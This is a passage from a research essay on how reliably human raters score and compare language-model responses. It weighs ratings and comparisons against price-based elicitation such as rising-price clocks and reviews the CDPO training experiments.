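Averaging rising and falling runs cancels habituation if habituation is equally strong in both directions. With prices, however, the two ways of running a clock downward have different incentives. One is to lower the payment for going back from A to B, which was suggested earlier as a correction for early exits. With this clock, leaving when the payment reaches the swap's value is still obviously dominant.

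In the other version, the rater holds B and the purchase price falls until the rater accepts. If the rater pays the accepted price, they can gain by waiting for a lower one, so answering truthfully is no longer a dominant strategy. The developer can fix this by treating the accepted price as the rater's stated value in the random-price mechanism. Accepting at one's true value is then a dominant strategy, but not an obviously dominant one.

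Perception researchers also vary the starting level, so that observers cannot learn to change their answer after a fixed number of steps. A clock's starting price can vary too without weakening the incentive to be truthful, as long as it does not depend on the rater's earlier answers. But a rater may take the starting price as a hint about value, whereas the first brightness level gives an observer no reason to see a light differently. If starting prices were spread evenly from 0 to 40 cents and had the same pull as in the Spanish survey, about 0.3, they would add an error with a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 cents to every exit price, unless the developer estimated the pull and corrected for it.

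The method of constant stimuli presents preset levels in random order. This prevents errors of habituation and expectation, which arise when observers know whether the levels are rising or falling, but it can take many answers. In Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's example, estimating one threshold takes 350 answers, 50 at each of seven levels. The observer notices level 4 in 40 per cent of presentations and level 5 in 74 per cent, which puts the 50 per cent point at about 4.3. A developer can spread the prices over many raters and pairs, as surveys do, because no rater would answer 350 questions about the same pair. If the developer carries out one randomly chosen answer, truthful answering remains the dominant strategy, because no answer changes any other price.

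A staircase needs fewer answers because it stays near the threshold. The level reverses direction each time the observer's answer changes, and the researcher averages the levels at the reversals, usually six to nine of them. A rater who refuses 40 cents would see 35 next, and after accepting that would see 40 again. One accidental refusal therefore does not end the run, whereas it does on a rising-price clock.

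Observers may work out the rule and anticipate the next reversal, so researchers often run two staircases at once and switch between them at random. With raters, each staircase could set the prices for a different pair of responses. Switching would be slow, though, if raters had to reread long answers.

When payment is real, a staircase gives raters the same reason to refuse early as a single follow-up price does. The developer can restore the incentive to answer truthfully by drawing one price in advance, inserting it at a random point among the staircase questions, and acting only on the answer to it. Raters then cannot influence the price that counts, so answering truthfully is a dominant strategy, though not an obviously dominant one. If that price is far from the others, raters may recognise it and take less care over the rest. When raters receive a flat fee and make no real purchases,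 using a staircase instead of a clock loses nothing, because the clock's incentive is already absent.

Blank trials could help with yes-saying. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, point out that a yes reflects both what people see and how ready they are to report it. They had 69 people look for faint grey circles on a checkerboard, and used four methods to find the contrast at which each person would be right 70 per cent of the time. In one method, a staircase, half the trials had no circles and the contrast depended on accuracy in both kinds of trial. People were right 71 per cent of the time at the contrast this method produced, compared with 84 to 85 per cent for the other three. One of those three also included blank trials but used contrast levels fixed in advance, so adding blanks was not enough by itself.

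The equivalent for raters would be an offer to swap a response for an identical copy. Anyone who agrees to pay for that is either not reading or saying yes too readily. With real payments, a rater can't gain by accepting and may lose money. These blank offers take time that raters could spend on real pairs, but they are among the few willingness-to-pay questions to which the developer knows the right answer.

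## How consistently raters score and compare model responses

A rising-price clock is worth using only if it is more reliable than the ratings and comparisons developers already collect. Outsiders can't easily tell how reliable those are. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and concluded that current disclosure about human feedback is too limited to show how well the resulting systems serve people with different views. Most public data on reliability comes from small academic studies and a few open datasets.

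### Asking the same rater twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

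Two coin tosses would match half the time, so 68 per cent is not very high. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would give the same answer twice in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The true chance of picking the favourite may be somewhat higher than 80 per cent, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a preference that turned into a tie counted as a mismatch.

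With only 75 repeats, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but it fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more mistakes on close calls. Because of this gap, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs that had a preferred response.

These raters were judging answers to their own questions, so rising-price questions with real payments would suit raters like them, but they often changed their minds.

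Ratings can be unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, in which the same person scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

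Ghafouri and colleagues picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. A wider search covered 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in a pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of the pairs. The median rater, however, gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the raters who contributed the most pairs were much more consistent than the others.

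The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real preference. Rising-price questions might handle some of these cases better. On a 100-point scale, raters have to give a greeting a number even if they don't care about greetings. If they are asked to pay to swap one greeting for another, they can refuse the first price every time. A comparison with a tie option would also let them express indifference, and it would cost less.

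### Agreement between raters

In an early study of chatbot comparisons, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that two people gave the same answer about 63 per cent of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 81 per cent when both picked a winner. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support chatbots, still uses these figures as its reference point. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported 62.7 per cent agreement, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half an agreement.

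Raters can even disagree about which model is better overall. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared the same 150 pairs of responses from two versions of a model. Two favoured one version, by 77 to 58 and by 82 to 51, while the third favoured the other by 70 to 68. Each person rated between 8 and 11 per cent of the pairs as ties.

Published agreement figures are often higher than this because researchers remove disagreements first. Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair and measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw comparisons. They then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose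 average preference rounded to zero raised it further to 0.878. Ratings of helpfulness had a kappa of 0.791.

Keeping only the most similar answers produces much of the agreement that seems to favor comparisons. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar answers would turn chance into perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues note that they selected answers in line with the earlier ratings dataset, so that dataset's 0.791 is inflated too. The 0.489 measured before selection is a better guide to what a developer gets from one rater.

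Raters sometimes agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored model responses, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. But a correlation depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on how carefully people score them. Suppose each rater's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.95 if the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 3 points, but only 0.34 if that standard deviation is 0.5 points. Developers often need raters to choose between two fairly good responses, which is closer to the second case.

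Scores also bunch at the top of the scale. In the data that Bansal and colleagues collected, about 80 per cent of the scores on a seven-point scale were above 4, and people gave a large share of responses a 7. On average, one person's score differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others, which is a lot when most scores are 5, 6 or 7. A rater who gives two responses a 7 cannot show that one is better. A rising-price clock also has a maximum, but the developer can raise it without changing what the lower prices mean.

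### Rating and comparing the same responses

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses independently. They turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher, then counted how often the two formats agreed. On 500 pairs judged by people, the formats disagreed 59 per cent of the time.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
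| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, but the comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings have a winner, but the comparison is a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. Reversals, where the two formats produced opposite winners, make up only 14 per cent of all pairs but a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner. Ratings also produced more ties than comparisons (41 per cent against 31 per cent), so comparisons separate similar responses better.

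The format does not account for all of this disagreement. Counting a pair as half an agreement when only one format gives a tie, the two formats agree 63.1 per cent of the time. Using the same scoring rule, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7 per cent agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others'. Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore seems to change the answer about as much as switching to another person does. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they combine individual answers in different ways.

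The format matters for at least one language model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now long outdated, judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its ratings matched its comparisons only 42 per cent of the time. A change of rater can't explain the mismatch, because the same model made both judgments.

Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between the formats. The strength of a rater's preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, and raters gave different ratings but no overall preference for only 7.4 per cent of pairs. But they scored both responses and then compared them in the same task, and a rater who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 will naturally say that A is better. The study therefore probably overstates how well the formats agree, while the result from Bansal and colleagues reflects differences between people as well as between formats. A developer who wants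 to compare rising-price questions with ratings should have the same raters use both on different days.

### Which format trains the better reward model

Wang and colleagues' reward models trained on ratings scored about the same overall on RewardBench as those trained on weighted comparisons, but the scores differed more within individual categories. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

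| Category | Ratings | Plain comparisons | Comparisons weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Hard chat | 84.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
| Reasoning | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.0 |

Plain comparisons did best on reasoning, where one answer is usually right and the other wrong. They did worse on safety and on hard chat, which includes choices between a good response and a great one. Giving more weight to strong preferences made up most of the shortfall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the answers, including how strong each preference is. That supports collecting preference strength, but a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" does so without prices.

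Bansal and colleagues found that whether ratings or comparisons train the better reward model can depend on how the results are evaluated. They trained one reward model on each kind of data and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. Human judges then evaluated the chosen responses against those of a stronger model. When the judges compared responses directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained one by 5.0.

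Only the first difference is large, and the reward models were trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements, with almost twice as many comparisons as ratings. Still, a developer who tests a clock-trained reward model only with willingness-to-pay questions could overestimate its quality. Testing with several formats, including one not used in training, would be safer.

### Position, length and cycles

The order of the responses can affect which one a rater prefers. Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. The ratings showed a similar gap, with the second response scoring higher in 39.3 per cent of pairs and lower in 33.9 per cent. Raters may remember the response they read last more vividly, or stronger models may have written the second response more often. Showing the responses in random order keeps a position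 effect from consistently favouring one model, but the effect still adds noise to each rater's judgements.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that people preferred longer responses, since the preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length. However, length had little chance to affect people's choices because the researchers limited every response to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which is far less than current models often write.

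Comparisons can also form cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Noise alone produces some cycles. If a rater compares three equally good responses in pairs and chooses at random each time, a quarter of the results are cycles. If the responses are evenly spaced in quality and the rater picks the better of two neighbours 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts cycles in about 7.5 per cent of cases. A developer needs to find more cycles than noise would produce before concluding that the rater's preferences are circular. Most preference datasets can't reveal cycles, because each response appears in only one comparison.

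A single set of ratings can't contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because numbers always have an order. This doesn't make the rater's underlying judgements more coherent. Rising-price questions about swapping one response for another can produce cycles, but they also allow a stricter check of consistency. If swapping C for B is worth 20 cents and swapping B for A is worth 15, swapping C for A should be worth 35. A rater who stops at 20 cents on that last swap has ranked the responses consistently but valued the differences between them inconsistently.

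### Changing the question or the training

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions and wording change the preferences people express. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then watched pairs of short drives and said which was better. Because everyone learned the same scoring rules, differences between the groups were unlikely to come from differences in taste.

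People can judge a drive by the points earned so far or by the quality of the moves. A car that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination has more points after three moves than one that heads straight there, but its moves were worse. The researchers tried to get people to use one rule or the other and measured how many choices matched the intended rule.

| What changed | People per group | Rule | Match without the change | Match with the change |
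|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the relevant number for each drive | 39 to 43 | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Screen shows the relevant number for each drive | 39 to 43 | Decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the rule | 10 | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in the rule | 10 | Decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
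| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question only | 9 | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question only | 9 | Decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards points by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already judged the paths that way. In a version of the game with random events, wording had no significant effect on how well choices matched the intended rule. The statistical tests count individual choices, but each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the evidence for a wording effect is weaker than the number of choices suggests.

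Training had larger effects, although the trained groups also saw a different question. It could even make people follow a rule they didn't fully accept. When asked afterwards how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to count points averaged 4.2 and those trained to judge decisions averaged 6.3. Trained raters may therefore agree with each other more only because they have learned the same rule.

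The results don't transfer directly to chatbot responses. The two rules differ because a drive continues after the clip ends, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training of language models concerns single responses, where the difference largely disappears. Asking about "immediate outcomes" also arguably changes the question, not just its wording. But introducing a rising-price clock changes the question at least as much. Raters asked "Which response is better?" may judge accuracy or clarity, while raters asked "Would you pay 30 cents for this one?" are judging how useful the response is to them personally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train an AI system.

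Ghafouri and colleagues looked for wording effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, 16.7 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. No one scored an identical prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording rather than from variation that would have appeared anyway.

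### Separating noise from taste

Raters may disagree because each of them wavers or because they want different things. If 70 per cent of raters always prefer A and 30 per cent always prefer B, a developer who asks each rater once can expect the same data as if every rater wavered and picked A 70 per cent of the time. In both cases, two different raters agree 58 per cent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 0.85. The developer can tell the cases apart only by repeating the question to each rater, because raters with fixed tastes always repeat their answers, while wavering raters do so 58 per cent of the time.

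The published figures suggest that much of the disagreement between raters comes from individuals changing their own choices. If raters repeat their own choices 68 per cent of the time and all usually prefer the same response in each pair, two different raters will also agree 68 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the raters usually prefer the other response, agreement between raters drops to about 62 per cent, close to what Bansal and colleagues observed. This is only a rough guide, because the 68 per cent figure and the one from Bansal and colleagues come from different people judging different responses.

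More data can reduce the effect of wavering. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time will pick it in most of three independent attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Asking more people measures a 70 to 30 split in taste more precisely but doesn't remove it, and the developer still has to decide what the model should do for the 30 per cent. More data also doesn't remove an error that all raters share, such as a reaction to the wording of the question.

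Filtering out careless raters is risky if the developer can't tell carelessness from unusual taste. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for chatbot users, who have no incentive to answer consistently. Users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people would pick the stronger model's response with probability p, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

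1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where η is 0 for someone who answers at random and 1 for someone who answers carefully. With p = 0.7, the careless user picks the stronger model half the time and the careful one 70 per cent of the time. The method estimates η from each user's record and keeps only the more attentive users. In their analysis, Cai and Li assume that the stronger model wins equally often for every attentive user. A careful user who likes the two models equally would also pick the stronger one half the time, and the filter would discard that user as careless.

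Removing inconsistent raters can change the results substantially. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise around a shared opinion. But the limits of the scale might explain part of the pattern. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, and random errors at the top of the scale can only lower a score. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

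A rising-price clock has a shared unit and an adjustable ceiling, which could reduce some of the noise but not the differences in taste, which it should record accurately. It could also make near-ties less harmful. If a rater slightly prefers A on Monday and B on Friday, the comparison label flips completely, while a willingness to pay that moves from 3 cents for A to 3 cents for B changes by only 6 cents. Any format that records the size of a preference well would have this benefit. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative or as emotionally supportive, would still disagree when using a clock, and clearer instructions would help them more.

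Incentives for truthful answers don't remove errors of perception. Suppose raters notice a bug in response B four times out of five. Swapping B for a working response is worth 60 cents to a rater who notices the bug and nothing to one who doesn't. If the price rises and payments are real, the first rater truthfully keeps saying yes until the price reaches 60 cents, and the second truthfully says no to the first price. Both follow the dominant strategy given what they saw, and the average label is 48 cents. Paying raters gives them a reason to read more carefully, but those who can't recognise the bug by reading would still miss it unless they were shown the result of running the code.

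## Training on stated willingness to pay for better responses

Whitfill and Slocum came closest to testing whether prices make better training data than comparisons. They proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the model a rater would prefer. They then had people put prices on better responses and trained language models on those prices.

### Why comparisons can pick the wrong model

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives sound advice on a health question but misspells a word in a birthday poem. Model 2 spells everything correctly but gives dangerous medical advice. One rater cares most about the medical error and prefers model 1. Another uses chatbots almost entirely for poems and prefers model 2. On each prompt taken separately, though, both raters choose the same response, because both dislike dangerous advice and spelling mistakes.

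The two raters therefore produce identical comparisons, however many the developer collects. Any algorithm that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both raters, so it picks the wrong one for one of them. This proof assumes comparisons are free of error, but allowing for errors wouldn't help here, because hardly anyone would waver over either choice.

Prices avoid the problem under some assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a rater's preferences between models are consistent enough for the value of a model to be a sum over all prompts x and responses y:

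value of a model = Σ (chance that the model answers x with y) × r(x, y)

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which model is best, and neither does adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt. Other changes can, so the developer needs to know how large the reward gap between two responses to one prompt is relative to the gap on another prompt. Prices make the gaps comparable by measuring both in cents.

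The same gap in the data appears when people differ in how much they care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that populations with fundamentally different welfare can produce identical comparisons. For example, if 51 users slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, the comparisons are the same as if the 51 had the strong preference.

Comparisons can do better if preferences have more structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. It proves that one comparison per person, from enough people, then identifies the response with the highest average utility. For example, if responses differ only in accuracy and polish, a rater who chooses one extra unit of accuracy over three extra units of polish must value a unit of accuracy more than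 three times as much as a unit of polish. If that ratio holds on every prompt, it also determines trade-offs between prompts.

This doesn't solve the problem in the health example. The theorem requires that the developer can find a pair of responses for every possible trade-off between features, which here would take a single prompt that sets medical accuracy against the spelling of a poem. The theorem also assumes that every person's weights have the same overall length, which rules out differences in how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that comparisons can fail, and how often they fail in practice depends on how well a reward model can transfer such ratios from one prompt to another.

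### How a yes-or-no answer can measure size

An answer to "Would you pay 50 cents for this swap?" is binary, like a comparison, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The first rater above might pay 50 cents to correct the medical advice but not the spelling, while the second might do the reverse. Their data would then differ, because both raters weigh each correction against the same 50 cents.

Suppose that swapping response B for response A is worth 35 cents to a rater, and the developer asks whether the rater would pay a price drawn at random between 0 and 100 cents. The rater says yes 35 per cent of the time. If the developer records 100 cents for each yes and 0 for each no, the records average 35 cents, and they would average 60 cents for a swap worth 60. A rater asked only to compare the responses would choose A every time in both cases, so those choices would not show the difference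 in value. A single price record is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 48 cents for the first swap, so the developer needs many records or a model that pools information across prompts.

Lewbel, McFadden and Linton (2011), in *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data*, developed more refined estimators for yes-or-no answers. Even with one answer per person, the estimators give percentiles as well as averages of what people would pay.

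A shared threshold for strength of preference can replace money as the common unit. Ge and colleagues also study asking people whether their preference is stronger than some threshold. If half of a population wants the opposite of what the other half wants, every plain comparison splits 50 to 50, whatever the two halves disagree about. Answers to the threshold question reveal what they disagree about, because people report strong preferences only on the pairs that matter to them. For almost any threshold, one such answer per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in a large population. A button marked "much better" could serve as the threshold question if everyone meant the same thing by it.

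Researchers have already used single price questions about AI, but only to value access to it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a random amount between $1 and $500, though nobody had to give anything up. The estimated median value was $11.48, but the mean was $124.50. The mean excludes any value above $500, an offer that 12 per cent refused. Raising the limit to $1,000 could increase the mean by as much as $60.

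With values this uneven, a reward model trained on raw dollars would mostly serve the minority who care or can pay the most. Whitfill and Slocum prevent this by dividing each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this also treats someone who depends on the tool as if they had no more at stake than someone who barely uses it.

### Prices from five raters

Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Raters ranked the responses and then typed the most they would pay to get the better one. This took 6 to 10 per cent longer than ranking alone. The raters earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement, and agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small set of shared pairs. In one version of the task, raters gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued other improvements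 relative to it. The published dataset mixes these relative values with the dollar amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one reward model on the amounts and another on comparisons to check that the amounts contained more than noise. The model trained on the amounts predicted them with a mean squared error 56 per cent lower than the other model's. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts had added nothing.

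That argument is weak, because training on squared error gives a model an advantage when it is tested on squared error. Suppose neither model's predictions are related to the amounts, but the comparison-trained model's predictions have the same average and variance as the amounts. The model trained on squared error learns to predict the average every time, so its error equals the variance of the amounts. The other model's error is twice as large, because the variance of its own predictions is added. The first model's error is therefore 50 per cent lower, even though it can't tell a high amount from a low one. The observed 56 per cent may still include some real information, but a measure that ignores scale, such as a rank correlation, would be fairer.

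### Adding up prices against counting wins

In their training experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a cardinal version, CDPO. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model, without training a separate reward model. CDPO uses squared error against the stated willingness to pay instead.

In the first experiment, raters judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose the better response and stated how much they would pay for it over the other. They also said which model they preferred overall. Training then adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture of the two. Here, DPO gives more weight to the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO adds up the dollar amounts and favours the model with the larger total. If model 1 is better by $6 on one prompt and worse by $1 on each of the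 other two, DPO favours model 2 and CDPO favours model 1.

CDPO favoured the model that the rater preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the rater was indifferent in 12 of these, so both methods were counted as right. Of the other 36, CDPO was right in 32 and DPO in 4.

This is good evidence that the sizes of preferences matter when people choose between models, and that typed amounts capture some of them. But raters who had priced all three differences could have added up their own numbers to reach an overall verdict, which would make CDPO look better than it is. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several ways of collecting the labels and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a lucky result more likely.

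The second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model, whose scores served as the true values. DPO used only which response scored higher, while CDPO used the exact difference between the scores. The CDPO-trained model earned 50 per cent more reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO-trained one did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if they yielded a tenth as much data, though the step counts suggest a seventh. These labels contained no errors, so the experiment shows how much perfect cardinal labels could help. Labels from raters who typed amounts or left a clock too early would help less.

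The third experiment used the human data to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Measure (per cent) | Comparisons (DPO) | Typed amounts (CDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
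| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. As the theory predicts, CDPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it gets more of the important pairs right and fewer of the stylistic ones.

The differences are small, however, and the third experiment's results have no error bars. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the gap of 2.1 points is about ten extra wins. Changing how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model also affected the results far more than changing the labels. On the first measure, CDPO scored 65.0 per cent and DPO 50.0 with a weaker penalty, while both scored 34.0 with a stronger one. CDPO matched or beat DPO on the first three measures at every setting tried, which is somewhat reassuring.

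### Do the labels need to be prices?

None of these experiments included a group that gave ratings or marked responses as slightly or much better. In the example with one $6 gain and two $1 losses, counting "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1 would favour model 1 too. Wang and colleagues recovered most of the difference between ratings and comparisons by weighting comparisons by strength, so a strength scale might well have matched the typed prices.

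*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best existing comparison of prices and ratings. In the study, 530 people in 52 countries talked to four anonymous models about four topics. After each set of conversations, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay, up to $10, for a weekly subscription to each. They bid under the random-price mechanism after comprehension checks, but the purchases were hypothetical. The table compares three models with a fourth, generic one. The last column shows the bid divided by the rating.

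| Model | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly bid | Cents per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the individual's past ratings | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's past ratings | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 7.6 |
| Given personal details in its prompt | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 6.1 |

On average, the bids and the ratings gave nearly the same relative sizes, so a developer who rescaled them would have learned about the same thing from either. Both were also more sensitive than rankings. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was just significant with ratings and narrowly missed significance with bids after correction for multiple tests, but it was far from significant with rankings (p = 0.31).

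For a single person on a single topic, the top model by ratings was also the top model by bids 72.3 per cent of the time. People bid shortly after rating the same conversations, so the agreement may partly reflect memory or a wish to be consistent. A price for a whole subscription may also behave differently from a price for one response.

*Artificial Aesthetics* seems to contradict this, because its ratings hardly predicted bids. Its 117 participants rated text from four models and then bid for access to the one they had chosen. Bids averaged $6.70, and 12.8 per cent of participants bid nothing. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of prose quality and originality was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, with a standard error of 65 cents. Ratings of prose and of function together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in bids.

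This is probably because each participant made only one bid, so the analysis could only compare bids from different people, who differ in income, how much they use AI and how seriously they take imaginary purchases. Kirk and colleagues compared several bids by the same person, which removes those differences. If this explanation is right, a developer should collect many prices from each rater and use the differences between that rater's prices, because a single price would be little evidence about the response.

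Developers may also be able to measure the strength of a preference without asking an extra question. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses how long raters take to choose, on the theory that quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. Reading speed and difficulty also affect response times, so the method compares times only within groups of similar judgements. Rising-price questions would have to outperform both ratings and response times, which take almost no extra effort to collect.

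### The untested step

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on people's answers to a rising price. Zhu and colleagues ran ascending clock auctions, but the bidders were language models. Whitfill and Slocum's results with typed amounts support using cardinal labels, but do not show whether rising-price questions would collect better ones.

Whitfill and Slocum defend the lack of real payments by citing Murphy and colleagues' finding that real and hypothetical values usually don't differ much, although other reviews found larger gaps. Small real payments are practical. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants used the random-price mechanism to bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn 50 cents if they succeeded, and they paid from a fixed sum that everyone received. However, those bids mainly measured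 how likely people thought they were to succeed, and people earn no such prize for getting a good response to their own question.

### An experiment that could settle it

The same pairs of responses should go to six randomly assigned groups, each of which answers in a different format.

| Group | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Rating | Scores both responses |
| Typed price, unpaid | States the most they would pay for the swap |
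| Typed price, paid | Does the same under the random-price mechanism |
| Price list, paid | Answers yes or no to every price on one screen |
| Passive clock, paid | Types a number, then watches the price rise to the secret price |
| Live clock, paid | Watches the price rise and presses a button to leave |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of using money as a unit, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of making the money real. Comparing the paid typed price with the passive clock would isolate the effect of watching a price rise. Comparing the two clocks would show whether answering live helps, though it added little in the Berlin auctions that Zhang reviews. If the price list did as well as the live clock, the benefit would be due to the yes-or-no questions rather than the rising price.

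It is hard to charge raters real money for text, because they have to read both responses to judge them, and after reading a good explanation they have little reason to buy it. The experiment should use outputs that people need to keep in order to use, such as working code, a formatted spreadsheet or an edited version of their own document. Raters could inspect both versions as images and receive the file only at the end. They should bring their own tasks so that they have a use for the result.

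Raters also can't decide which response they start with. If they first said which response they preferred and then received the other one, anyone who wanted A could claim to prefer B and get A free. A separate panel should judge the pairs beforehand, and the rater should start with the response the panel liked less. At the end, the researchers would draw one pair at random and carry out the rater's answer for it. Raters in the rating group would receive the response they scored higher.

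All raters would return a week later to judge some of the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the best available guide to the number of repeats needed. Its repeat rate of 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Detecting an improvement from 68 to 75 per cent with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 650 repeats in each group. The same study discarded 151 of 972 judgements for problems such as failed attention checks, and similar losses are likely in a new study. If 150 people in each group repeated six pairs each, about 760 repeats per group would remain after those losses. The surplus over 650 is smaller than it seems because each person's answers resemble one another.

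Within each group, each half of the raters would see a different version of the format. The clocks could start at 5 or 25 cents, the price lists could end at $1 or $2, and the ratings could use five or ten points. The researchers would divide each shift in the answers by the standard deviation of the answers, so that cents and rating points are comparable. The live clock should also run with two step sizes, to detect early exits caused by raters making a new error at each price. A few offers to swap a response for an identical copy would identify raters who agree to everything.

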